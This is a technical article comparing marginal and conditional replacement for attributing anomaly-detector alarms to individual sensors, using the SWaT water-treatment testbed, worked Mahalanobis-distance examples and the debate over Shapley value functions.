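# Marginal and conditional replacement in explaining which sensor set off an anomaly alarm

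## How an alarm over many sensors is traced to one of them

In a plant with many sensors, a detector combines all the readings into one number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An operator can't tell from the score alone which sensor to check first. After an alarm, anomaly attribution breaks the score down into one number per sensor, so that a technician can start with the highest-ranked sensor instead of checking them all.

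A common way to get those numbers is to replace a sensor's readings with normal ones and see how far the score falls. The replacements can come from any of the sensor's readings in normal operation (marginal replacement), or only from those that occur when the other sensors read as they do now (conditional replacement). The two methods can rank the sensors differently for the same alarm.

### The SWaT water plant

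Much of the research on this problem uses data from one plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a working, scaled-down plant that filters five gallons of water a minute. Its six stages run from a raw-water tank through chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to a store of treated water. The team ran the plant continuously for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators every second, collecting 946,722 samples. The actuators are pumps and valves, and attribution studies treat their recorded states as additional sensors.

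The plant ran normally for the first seven days. On the other four, the team attacked it, mostly by altering sensor values on their way to the controllers. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the data page of the centre that runs the testbed, gives 41 attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36, which *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes as the attacks with a physical effect. Of these 36, 26 hit a single point in a single stage. In one, the team raised the reading of LIT-301, the level gauge on the tank that feeds the ultrafiltration unit, to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded by pumping water to the next stage, and the real level fell below its low mark. Because the team logged what it altered and when, researchers can check a ranking of sensors against the points that were attacked.

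The readings in such a plant constrain one another. Valve MV-101 controls the flow into the raw-water tank and meter FIT-101 measures that flow, so the meter normally reads near zero when the valve is shut. Normal operation covers only a small part of the possible combinations of the 51 readings, which the literature calls the data manifold. A shut valve together with a strong flow lies off the manifold, although either reading alone would be ordinary.

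### Windows and anomaly scores

Most detectors score a window, a short stretch of readings from all sensors at once. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 50 time steps on SWaT, so each input to its detectors holds 50 × 51 = 2,550 numbers. Franco de la Peña and colleagues use 10 steps. Such a detector is a function $f$ that maps a window $W$ to a score $f(W)$.

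Examples of faults and attacks are scarce, and the next one may look like none of the last, so engineers usually train the detector on normal data only. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, set out the two scores that such detectors most often produce:

- **Reconstruction error**, $f(W) = \lVert W - \hat W \rVert^2$. An autoencoder, a neural network in two halves, compresses the window to a few numbers and then rebuilds it as $\hat W$. Having learned from normal windows alone, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly.
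- **Negative log-likelihood**, $f(W) = -\log p(W)$. Here the model is a probability density $p$ fitted to normal data, and a window that normal operation rarely produces gets a high score.

Some detectors forecast the next readings from the previous ones and use the forecasting error in the same way. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) trained three neural networks of this kind in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a study of industrial control systems (ICS). They set the alarm threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the error on normal data held back from training.

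### Ranking sensors by their own error

A reconstruction error is a sum of squared errors, one for each sensor, so ranking the sensors by their own errors is a way to attribute an alarm with very little computation. But as Takeishi and Kawahara point out, a healthy sensor can have a large error when a sensor correlated with it fails.

For example, a tank might have two level gauges, both scaled so that their normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model compresses the two readings to their average and rebuilds both from it. In normal operation the gauges nearly agree, so the errors are tiny. If gauge A fails and reads 2 while gauge B correctly reads 0, the average is 1 and the model rebuilds both readings as 1. Each gauge then has a squared error of 1, so the errors don't distinguish the broken gauge from the healthy one.

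Process engineers call this smearing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, derived it for principal component analysis, the linear counterpart of an autoencoder. Each sensor's squared error depends on a weighted mix of all the readings, and in a well-fitted model the mixing tends to be strongest between sensors that normally move together. Even when only one sensor is faulty and every other sensor is at its average, the largest squared error may belong to a sensor that is working properly. In their simulation with six variables and two simultaneous faults, ranking by squared error isolated the faults correctly in no more than 7% of cases. Looking for the readings furthest from their own averages did better.

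The method is weak but still useful on realistic attacks. Fung and colleagues tested it on SWaT, WADI (a related water-distribution testbed) and a simulated chemical plant. Among the attacks that their three neural detectors caught, the manipulated sensor had the largest error in 24% to 39% of cases, depending on the detector, and was missing from the top ten in about 30%. Smearing is only part of the reason. The plant also responds to an attack, so other sensors' readings really do become abnormal. One SWaT attack falsified AIT-504, a conductivity sensor behind the reverse-osmosis unit. The sensor's own error was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had begun to react.

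### Attribution by replacement

Replacement uses the whole anomaly score instead of one sensor's share of the error. Write $W_{-j}$ for the context, meaning the readings of every sensor in the window except sensor $j$, and $W'_j$ for a normal stretch of readings put in place of sensor $j$'s own. The attribution of sensor $j$ is the score of the window minus the average score after the replacement:

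$$\phi_j = f(W) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(W_{-j},\, W'_j)\big]$$

If the score drops a long way when normal readings stand in for sensor $j$, then $\phi_j$ is large and the sensor goes to the top of the list. The formula leaves open where $W'_j$ comes from. Mishra and colleagues write the two options as

$$\text{marginal: } W'_j \sim p(W_j) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } W'_j \sim p(W_j \mid W_{-j})$$

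where $p$ describes normal operation. Take the flow meter FIT-101 at a moment when its valve is shut. Marginal replacement draws from all of the meter's normal readings, including those from hours when the valve was open. Conditional replacement draws only from readings that go with a shut valve and with the rest of the plant as it now stands. Few if any stored windows match the context exactly, so in practice the conditional distribution needs an estimate.

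When sensor $j$ is independent of the others, the context carries no information about it. The two distributions are then identical, and so are the two attributions. Mishra and colleagues also bound the gap in the general case:

$$|\phi_j^{\text{cond}} - \phi_j^{\text{marg}}| \le L \cdot W_1$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change as sensor $j$'s readings change. The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the average distance one would have to shift the readings of one distribution to turn it into the other. This is only an upper bound. Strong dependence allows a large gap but does not guarantee one, because the detector may barely respond to that sensor.

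A small calculation makes the difference concrete. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, illustrate their method with two variables of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Their anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean after allowing for correlation. For normally distributed data it is twice the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. With readings $a$ and $b$ it comes to

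$$f(a,b) = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

Suppose sensor A reads 1.8 and sensor B reads −0.6. Neither value is unusual alone, but the two sensors normally rise and fall together, so the score is 14.8. A common alarm threshold for two variables is about 7.4, the 97.5% point of the chi-square distribution. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the mean of each distribution in place of the draws.

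The marginal mean is 0 for both sensors. Setting A to 0 lowers the score to 1, so A's attribution is 13.8. Setting B to 0 lowers the score to 9, so B's attribution is 5.8. The conditional mean of each sensor depends on the other's reading. It is about −0.48 for A when B reads −0.6, and about 1.44 for B when A reads 1.8. Replacing A's reading with its conditional mean lowers the score to 0.36, and doing the same for B lowers it to 3.24, so the attributions are 14.4 for A and 11.6 for B. A has the larger attribution in both cases, but B's rises from about 42% of A's to about 80%. Averaging the score over random draws instead of using the mean would lower both attributions by the same amount, about 2.8 in the marginal case and 1 in the conditional case.

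### Shapley values and the value function

The marginal attributions, 13.8 and 5.8, add up to 19.6, which is more than the score itself. Replacing either sensor removes the part of the score that comes from the disagreement between A and B, so both attributions include that part in full. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this double counting. Starting with no sensor known, we reveal the sensors one by one and record how much each changes the score. A sensor's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

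This requires a value function $v(S)$, a rule that says what the score is when only the sensors in a set $S$ are known. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ sensors, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sensors in $S$ come before $j$.

For the two sensors above, with unknown readings set to their marginal mean, the value function is 0 when neither is known, 9 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 14.8 for both. If A comes first, it adds 9 and B then adds 5.8. If B comes first, it adds 1 and A then adds 13.8. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 11.4 for A and 3.4 for B, which sum to 14.8. Replacing a single sensor measures only what that sensor adds when it comes last. Using conditional means gives a different value function (3.24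 for A alone, 0.36 for B alone) and different Shapley values.

| Method | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replacement, marginal | 13.8 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Single replacement, conditional | 14.4 | 11.6 | 26.0 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 11.4 | 3.4 | 14.8 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 8.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |

The Shapley value determines how to divide the score among the sensors once the value function $v$ is fixed, but defining $v$ still requires a choice between marginal and conditional replacement. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. They note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are mutually independent.

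People lean towards marginal replacement because it takes less computation. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser considered conditional means but preferred plain means, partly because the whole sum then reduces to a short formula that needs no loop over subsets. A general detector has no such shortcut. With 51 sensors, the full sum runs over $2^{50}$ subsets for each sensor, more than a thousand trillion. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to the resulting scores, normally with marginal replacements. Franco de la Peña and colleagues instead reduce the number of players by treating a sensor's whole trajectory through the window as one player, whereas a standard analysis would treat every reading as one. They fill in the absent sensors from 500 background windows.

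### Measuring a ranking

Top-K recall is the share of truly affected sensors that appear among the K highest-ranked ones, averaged over anomalous windows. If an attack alters two sensors and the method ranks them second and seventh, top-3 recall is 0.5 and top-10 recall is 1. Ranking 51 sensors at random would give an average top-3 recall of 3/51, or about 0.06. With only ten sensors, top-10 recall is 1 for any ranking.

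Mean reciprocal rank suits cases with a single right answer. It averages 1 divided by the position of the true sensor, so positions 1, 2 and 10 in three trials give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Takeishi and Kawahara use it for tests in which they disturb one feature of a normal data point and check where that feature ranks. First place raises the score heavily, while tenth and twentieth place differ little. Fung and colleagues prefer the average position divided by the number of sensors, where lower is better and each step down the ranking counts equally.

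By these measures, methods that perturb the input do not always beat ranking sensors by raw error, which takes little computation. On three datasets, Fung and colleagues found that the average position at the moment of the alarm was 0.14 to 0.19 for raw error and 0.19 to 0.22 for SHAP, the family of Shapley estimators that includes KernelSHAP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP because they applied it to the forecast of the sensor with the largest error, which may be a healthy one. The attribution methods did outperform raw error when the input window coincided with the start of the attack.

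In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) tested a replacement method on a diesel engine with artificial faults and found that it did about as well as picking the sensor with the largest adjusted error. Their method estimates a healthy value for the suspect sensor from engine speed, torque and one other sensor, then checks whether inserting that value improves the prediction of yet another sensor. It led to a diagnosis for 77.3% of the faulty groups of readings, and 92.1% of those diagnoses were correct. Picking the sensor with the largest adjusted error led to a diagnosis for 78.0%, and 91.8% of those were correct. The engine had five monitored sensors, ran steadily and had one fault at a time, which is a much easier setting than a water plant reacting to an attack.

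## Why replacing one sensor at a time distorts the ranking

The case against marginal replacement rests on four premises:

1. Sensors in a plant depend on one another.
2. Replacing one sensor's readings without regard to the others breaks that dependence.
3. The detector gives the broken combination a high score, or an arbitrary one.
4. That response becomes part of the replaced sensor's attribution, by an amount that differs from sensor to sensor.

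If all four premises hold, the ranking depends on both the fault and the replacements. There is an objection to each premise. The most serious is that the detector is working correctly when it gives an impossible combination a high score, because engineers train it to give high scores to combinations that normal operation doesn't produce.

### Sensors depend on one another

A few events usually drive many of a plant's measurements at once. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) describes the measurements as reflections of the same underlying events, and works through a chemical process whose three quality variables have pairwise correlations of 0.59, 0.73 and 0.82. With correlations like these, a linear prediction from any two of the variables explains 53% to 76% of the variance in the third.

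Some sensors are less predictable, and the dependence between sensors can change with the operating state. A flow meter may follow a pump's speed while the valve is open but stay near zero when the valve is shut, whatever the pump does. So the argument applies more to some sensors, and at some times, than others.

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Take three sensors with normally distributed readings, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. Given the readings of two of them, the best estimate of the remaining one is

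$$m = 0.474 \times (\text{sum of the other two readings})$$

and the variance left around that estimate is $s^2 = 0.147$. When two sensors read 2, the other should read about 1.9, give or take 0.4.

### Marginal replacement breaks the dependence

Statisticians know the problem from permutation importance, a method that shuffles one column of a dataset to see how much a model relies on it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats a well-known example in which shuffling personal records can combine real values into impossible records, such as those of children who are retired or people who finished high school before they were born.

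The same thing happens when an explanation method combines parts of two real data points. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian et al., 2021) shows this with data that lie on a ring in the plane. KernelSHAP takes its background points from the ring, but it evaluates the model at points that take one coordinate from the explained point and the other from a background point, and many of these lie off the ring.

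In the three-sensor example, suppose two sensors read 2 and we replace the remaining sensor's reading with marginal draws. Most draws are below 1, although we would expect a reading near 1.9 given the other two. We use the squared Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score, with the usual 97.5% threshold for three variables, about 9.3. About 85% of the marginal draws then produce a combination that would itself set off an alarm, compared with only about 2% of conditional draws.

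One could object that the remaining 15% of marginal draws are harmless, and that with weaker correlations most of them would be. That is true, and it limits the size of the effect. A better objection is that the window was abnormal to begin with. If a sensor has failed, its reading already conflicts with the others, so it is no criticism of a replacement that the window lies off the data manifold. What matters is whether the replacement brings the window back. Conditional draws usually do so when the other sensors are healthy, and marginal draws usually don't. (Several sensors failing together is a harder case for both.)

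Marginal replacement also disrupts only the relations between sensors. Mishra and colleagues define both kinds of replacement as replacing a sensor's whole trajectory through the window, so even a marginal draw keeps that sensor's own pattern over time.

### Detectors are meant to score impossible readings

Most of the evidence that models go wrong on such inputs comes from models that predict a label or a quantity. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of random noise. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses a regression simulation with ten features, two of them correlated, in which the true importance of each feature is known. It concludes that permutation methods mislead when a flexible model is trained on correlated features.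 Such a model has few or no training examples where one of the pair is high and the other low, so its predictions there are extrapolations.

These results apply only partly to anomaly detectors, because a detector has a correct output for an image of noise, a high score, while a digit classifier has none. For classifiers, Qiu and colleagues propose adding a component, based on anomaly detection, that estimates how likely each altered image is to come from the original data, and giving unlikely images less weight. An anomaly detector already outputs that kind of estimate. Takeishi and Kawahara rely on this in their attribution method, which replaces missing features by searching near the original input for values that lower the anomaly score. The search would be of little use if scores away from normal data were meaningless.

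So the claim that "the model is undefined there" is much weaker for detectors than for classifiers. It still applies in some cases, because trained detectors are imperfect. For instance, the autoencoder that compresses two level gauges to their average rebuilds a reading of 10 on both gauges without error and scores it 0, although no normal reading is close to 10. How often a real detector makes this kind of error depends on its architecture and training data.

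Marginal replacement can mislead even when the detector has no blind spots. Suppose the detector is perfect and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the true correlations. When all three sensors read 2, the score is 4.3, well below the threshold. If we replace any one of them with marginal draws, the average score rises to 35.4. The detector is right to score these spliced combinations as abnormal. But the score rises because the draws don't fit the other two sensors' readings, and the formula attributes the increase to the replaced sensor, whose actual reading was fine. Each of the three healthy sensors gets an attribution of −31.1.

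### How the response enters each attribution

For this detector, we can work out exactly how much of an attribution comes from the clash. Process engineers call the squared Mahalanobis distance the $T^2$ statistic, and in 1995 Mason, Tracy and Young showed how to split it into independent parts. Niu, Cheng and Qiu (2024), in *A multivariate process quality correlation diagnosis method based on grouping technique*, summarise the two-variable case. An unconditional term depends on one reading alone, and a conditional term depends on how the other reading relates to it. With three sensors, if we take sensor $j$ last and write $x$ for its reading, the split is

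$$f(W) = f_{\text{others}} + \frac{(x-m)^2}{s^2}$$

The first term is the score of the other two sensors alone, so replacing sensor $j$ does not change it. The second term is the squared difference between sensor $j$'s reading and its expected reading given the other two, divided by the conditional variance. The attribution is therefore the second term minus its average after replacement.

Conditional draws have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, so for them the average is 1. Marginal draws have mean 0 and variance 1. Their average squared distance from $m$ is $1 + m^2$, which makes the average of the second term $(1+m^2)/s^2$. This gives

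$$\phi^{\text{cond}} = \frac{(x-m)^2}{s^2} - 1$$

$$\phi^{\text{marg}} = \phi^{\text{cond}} - \left[\frac{1+m^2}{s^2} - 1\right]$$

Marginal replacement subtracts the term in square brackets from the conditional attribution. This term depends on the other sensors, through $m$, but not on $x$, the reading under suspicion. It is largest for the sensor whose expected reading, given the other sensors, is far from average.

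A deduction of equal size for every sensor would leave the ranking unchanged, and this is the natural objection to the last premise. One might also hope to remove the deduction by calibration, that is, by measuring each sensor's average attribution on normal windows and subtracting it. Here calibration would achieve nothing. By symmetry the average is the same for all three sensors, while the deduction in any particular window depends on what the other sensors read at that moment. Two faults show how much it can vary:

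| Case and sensor | Reading | Expected reading $m$ | Conditional attribution | Deduction | Marginal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stuck sensor | 0 | 1.89 | 23.4 | 30.1 | −6.8 |
| A: each healthy sensor | 2 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 11.9 | −5.4 |
| B: sensor with a spike | 6 | 0 | 243.3 | 5.8 | 237.5 |
| B: each healthy sensor | 0 | 2.84 | 53.8 | 60.6 | −6.8 |

(The figures are rounded, so some rows are off by 0.1.)

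### Case A: a sensor stuck at its average

In case A, one sensor is stuck at 0 while the other two correctly read 2. The score is 28.6, about three times the threshold. Conditional replacement gives the stuck sensor a reading near 1.9, and the average score drops to 5.2, which would end the alarm. The stuck sensor gets an attribution of 23.4, compared with 6.5 for each healthy sensor.

Marginal replacement ranks the stuck sensor last. Its conditional attribution is 16.8 higher than that of a healthy sensor, but its deduction is 18.3 larger because both of its neighbours are far from average. Replacing its reading raises the average score from 28.6 to 35.4. A marginal attribution is positive only if the sensor's reading fits the context worse than random draws do on average. The stuck sensor's reading of 0 fits its two neighbours at 2 very badly, but draws scattered around 0 fit them slightly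 worse on average.

Marginal replacement ranks the stuck sensor below the other two whenever the correlation is positive and the healthy pair share a reading other than 0. Conditional replacement ranks the stuck sensor first only if the correlation exceeds 0.5, so it is less reliable than the table suggests. At lower correlations, the reading of 0 is not surprising enough, and the two readings of 2 get larger attributions.

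Shapley values based on marginal replacement also rank the stuck sensor below the healthy ones. Setting unknown readings to their means, as Mayrhofer and Filzmoser do, gives the stuck sensor a Shapley value of 0 and each healthy sensor 14.3. In their formula, a sensor's Shapley value is its distance from its mean multiplied by a weighted sum of all the sensors' distances, so a sensor that reads exactly its mean always gets 0, however badly that reading fits the rest. Using random draws instead of means would lower all three values equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

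Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a similar example with five variables, again with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The readings are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5, and the score is 44.9 against a threshold of 15.1. They explain this point in two ways, first with plain means as the reference and then with reference values that take account of the readings their algorithm judges to be regular:

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
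|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, plain means | 0 | −5.1 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 24.8 |
| Shapley value, context-based reference | 34.9 | 7.1 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

With plain means as the reference, their procedure flags the last three variables. With the context-based reference it flags the first two, so the two sets don't overlap. This example has no known fault, and they don't call either answer wrong. They say the plain means explain how far the point lies from the data as a whole, while the context-based reference explains which readings disagree with their neighbours.

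### Case B: a spike

In case B, one sensor jumps to 6 while the other two read 0, and marginal replacement works very well. It gives the faulty sensor 237.5 and each healthy one −6.8. Conditional replacement also ranks the faulty sensor first, with 243.3, but it gives each healthy sensor 53.8. With one neighbour at 6 and the other at 0, a healthy sensor is expected to read 2.8, so its correct reading of 0 looks too low. Here the deduction in marginal replacement falls mainly on the healthy sensors and cancels the blame wrongly assigned to them.

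Process engineers have studied this pattern under another name. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) use a measure called the reconstruction-based contribution to find faults among 18 sensors on a light aircraft. For the $T^2$ score and a model that keeps all its principal components, this measure equals $(x-m)^2/s^2$, which is the conditional attribution without the −1. If one sensor is faulty and all the others are at their averages, no healthy sensor can rank above the faulty one. For large faults, this remains approximately true when the other sensors are not at their averages.

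The guarantee covers the order of the sensors but not the margin between them. In case B each healthy sensor's contribution is 22% of the faulty one's. This is the same smearing that affects reconstruction errors. To keep it from causing false diagnoses, Cartocci and colleagues keep a running tally for each sensor. The tally rises by 0.01 when the sensor ranks first and falls by 0.005 when it doesn't, and the system declares a fault when the tally reaches 0.2. At ten samples a second, a sensor has to rank first for at least two seconds before the system declares a fault.

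### Signed and absolute attributions

In case A all three marginal attributions are negative, so sorting by absolute value reverses the ranking by signed value. The stuck sensor ranks last by signed value, at −6.8 against −5.4, but first by absolute value, with 39% of the total. Mishra and colleagues rank sensors by signed attribution but use absolute values in their confidence score, which measures how much of the total attribution goes to the true cause.

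Ranking sensors by the absolute values of their attributions doesn't solve the problem. A large negative attribution shows only that the replacement values didn't fit the other sensors' readings, which can happen as easily with a healthy sensor as with a faulty one. Suppose one sensor wrongly reads 3.5 while the other two correctly read 2. The score is 21.7, which also triggers an alarm. The marginal attributions are −13.7 for the faulty sensor and −50.4 for each healthy one, so here the signed ranking is right, but the absolute ranking puts the faulty sensor last.

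An operator who doesn't yet know the fault can't tell which convention to use. With conditional replacement, the choice hardly matters. In this example, a conditional attribution can't fall below −1. The sensor reading 3.5 gets an attribution of 16.5 and each healthy sensor gets 1.5, so the order is the same under either convention.

### Readings that are ordinary alone and wrong in context

In one case, the faulty reading of 6 is six standard deviations from the mean, and a simple limit on that sensor would have caught it. In the other, the stuck sensor's reading of 0 is its most typical value, and only a comparison with the other sensors shows that it is wrong. Marginal replacement is most misleading for faults of this second type, because it compares a sensor with its own overall history, where the reading looks normal.

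These are also the faults for which a plant most needs a detector that looks at all the sensors together. Both types occur in practice. Mishra and colleagues inject artificial faults into data from a blast furnace, including a spike, which resembles case B, and a signal dropout, which sets a sensor to zero for the entire window. If the readings have already been standardised, zero is the sensor's average and the dropout is a version of case A. Otherwise, zero may be so abnormal that either method can easily trace the fault.

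Research on permutation importance offers some indirect support. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* reports that restricting the permutations made importance measures much better at finding the variables that had generated the data. However, that work measures how much a model relies on each variable overall, while explaining an alarm means explaining a single window. For alarms, the size of the benefit depends on how many of a plant's faults look normal when each sensor is viewed separately, and only experiments on real plants can determine that.

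### A bound on the gap between the two attributions

The deduction has a simple formula only because the example's detector is simple. For detectors in general, the only result is Mishra and colleagues' upper bound on the gap, $L \cdot W_1$, where $L$ is the score's Lipschitz constant (its fastest rate of change) and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of replacements.

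Both attributions start from the same score $f(W)$ and subtract an average score after replacement, so $f(W)$ cancels in their difference and leaves the difference between two averages of the same function. If we pair each conditional draw with a marginal draw, the two scores in a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the draws, so the two averages differ by at most $L$ times the average distance. This holds for every way of forming the pairs, and the smallest possible average distance is $W_1$, so the attributions differ by at most $L W_1$.

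The bound can be loose. For a squared score such as the Mahalanobis distance, $L$ is finite only if the readings are limited to a fixed range, because the score gets steeper the further a reading moves from $m$. If we confine the readings in case A to the range from −4 to 4, then $L$ is about 80 for the stuck sensor and $W_1$ is about 1.9, which gives a bound of about 152, five times the actual gap of 30.1. If two sensors' conditional attributions differ by more than the sum of their bounds, marginal replacement must rank the two in the same order, but a large bound doesn't show that the ranking changes.

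Mishra and colleagues call the gap the bias of marginal replacement and describe it as a systematic error. The inequality doesn't establish that, because it only limits the difference between two numbers. Exchanging the two distributions leaves it unchanged, so it is just as much a limit on the "bias" of conditional replacement. The gap is an error only if the conditional attribution is correct, which is part of a wider dispute over Shapley value functions. Testing the methods on a known fault avoids this assumption. By that standard, conditional replacement is clearly better in case A. In case B, both methods find the faulty sensor, and marginal replacement separates it more cleanly from the healthy ones.

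## Whether an explanation should follow the detector or the data

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the conditional attribution is the correct one. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its value function with conditional expectations but computed it with marginal replacements, on the simplifying assumption that features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, saw the marginal version as a poor approximation and worked on a better one. Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum replied in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the value function should have been defined with marginal replacements in the first place.

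Many examples in this dispute involve models that predict something about a person, such as income or default risk. The arguments only partly apply to anomaly detectors, mainly because a window that sets off an alarm is already off the data manifold.

### The case for conditioning

Aas and colleagues take the definition of a value function literally. When we know only the features in a set $S$, the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional expectation

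$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

where $x_S$ stands for the known values. They warn that marginal replacement can give very wrong explanations when features depend strongly on one another, even if the model is linear.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this on an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector built from random decision trees, separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers had built the outliers to be anomalous in the first five features, so they knew the right answer and counted an explanation as wrong unless those features got the five largest Shapley values.

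With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement had a far lower error rate at every noise level. Marginal draws often combine features from a 0 point with features from a 1 point, so the calculation itself produces outliers, even after it has replaced all five faulty features.

This is good evidence that marginal Shapley values can mislead even when the detector makes no mistakes on its data. But the comparison makes conditional replacement look better than it would in practice. Frye and colleagues knew the formulas that generated both the normal points and the outliers, so they could draw from the exact conditional distributions. In a plant, engineers have to estimate those distributions, usually from normal data alone.

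Frye and colleagues also argue from models that behave identically on real data. Suppose that, on the data manifold, one feature is a function of the others. Then one can rewrite any model to compute this feature from the others instead of taking it as an input. The rewritten model gives the same output for every real data point, but replacing the feature no longer has an effect, so the feature's marginal attribution is zero. Its conditional attribution stays the same because it depends only on the model's outputs at points that can occur.

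The researchers showed the effect with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution of sex fell to zero, but the two versions had similar conditional attributions.

A developer can exploit this to hide what a classifier uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) recounts a 2020 example by Slack and colleagues, who started with classifiers that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, for realistic inputs. They changed the classifiers only off the data manifold, and the marginal attribution of the sensitive attribute disappeared. An auditor relying on that attribution would have missed their use of the attribute.

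Plant operators have little reason to fear this kind of fraud, but something similar could happen by accident. Two training runs can produce detectors that give normal windows the same scores but score other windows differently, and marginal replacement may then rank the sensors differently for the same alarm. Conditional replacement prevents this less reliably for alarms than for ordinary predictions, because the window behind the alarm is itself off the manifold and the two detectors may already score it differently.

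### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real quantity from the number that a program receives. Shutting a valve in the plant stops the flow, but the program receives the valve state and the flow reading as two numbers, and an analyst can overwrite either without changing the other. They argue that to explain the output, we only need to know how these numbers cause it, whatever the causal relations in the plant.

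To measure what an input does, then, we should set it to a value and leave the rest as they usually are. Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes such an intervention as $do(X_S = x_S)$ and separates it from merely observing the value. If we observe a shut valve, we also revise what we expect of the flow, so part of the change in the expected output may be due to the flow. If we set the number ourselves, the other inputs $X_{\bar S}$ keep their usual joint distribution:

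$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is marginal replacement.

A short proof shows that conditional Shapley values can credit an input the model never uses. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the two always be equal. The value functions are:

| Known inputs | Conditional | Marginal |
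|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $X_2$ only | $x_2$ | 1/2 |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

Since $x_2 = x_1$, averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12\big[(x_1 - \tfrac12) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = \tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac14$$

$$\phi_2^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac12\big[(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12) + (x_1 - x_1)\big] = 0$$

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. The conditional version gives each input a credit of 1/4, although the model ignores $X_2$. $X_2$ also gets credit when the inputs are only partly correlated. If they are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the expected output given $x_2$ alone is $\rho x_2$, and the same steps give $X_2$ a Shapley value of $\rho x_2 / 2$.

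In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) state an axiom called Dummy, which requires an input that never affects the output to get zero attribution. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement also gave credit to the other seven.

Conditional replacement also has a practical weakness when the conditional expectations are computed directly from the data. If each value in a data point is unique in the dataset, as is common with continuous measurements, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that point. Every feature then gets the same Shapley value, whatever the model computes. Averaging over similar points helps, but it's unclear how similar they should be.

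In a fairness audit, conditional values can give credit to a barred attribute that the model does not use directly. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees this credit will wrongly conclude that the model uses the attribute. Frye and colleagues want the auditor to see it, because a model can discriminate by sex through other features. They say that conditional values measure the model's dependence on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula.

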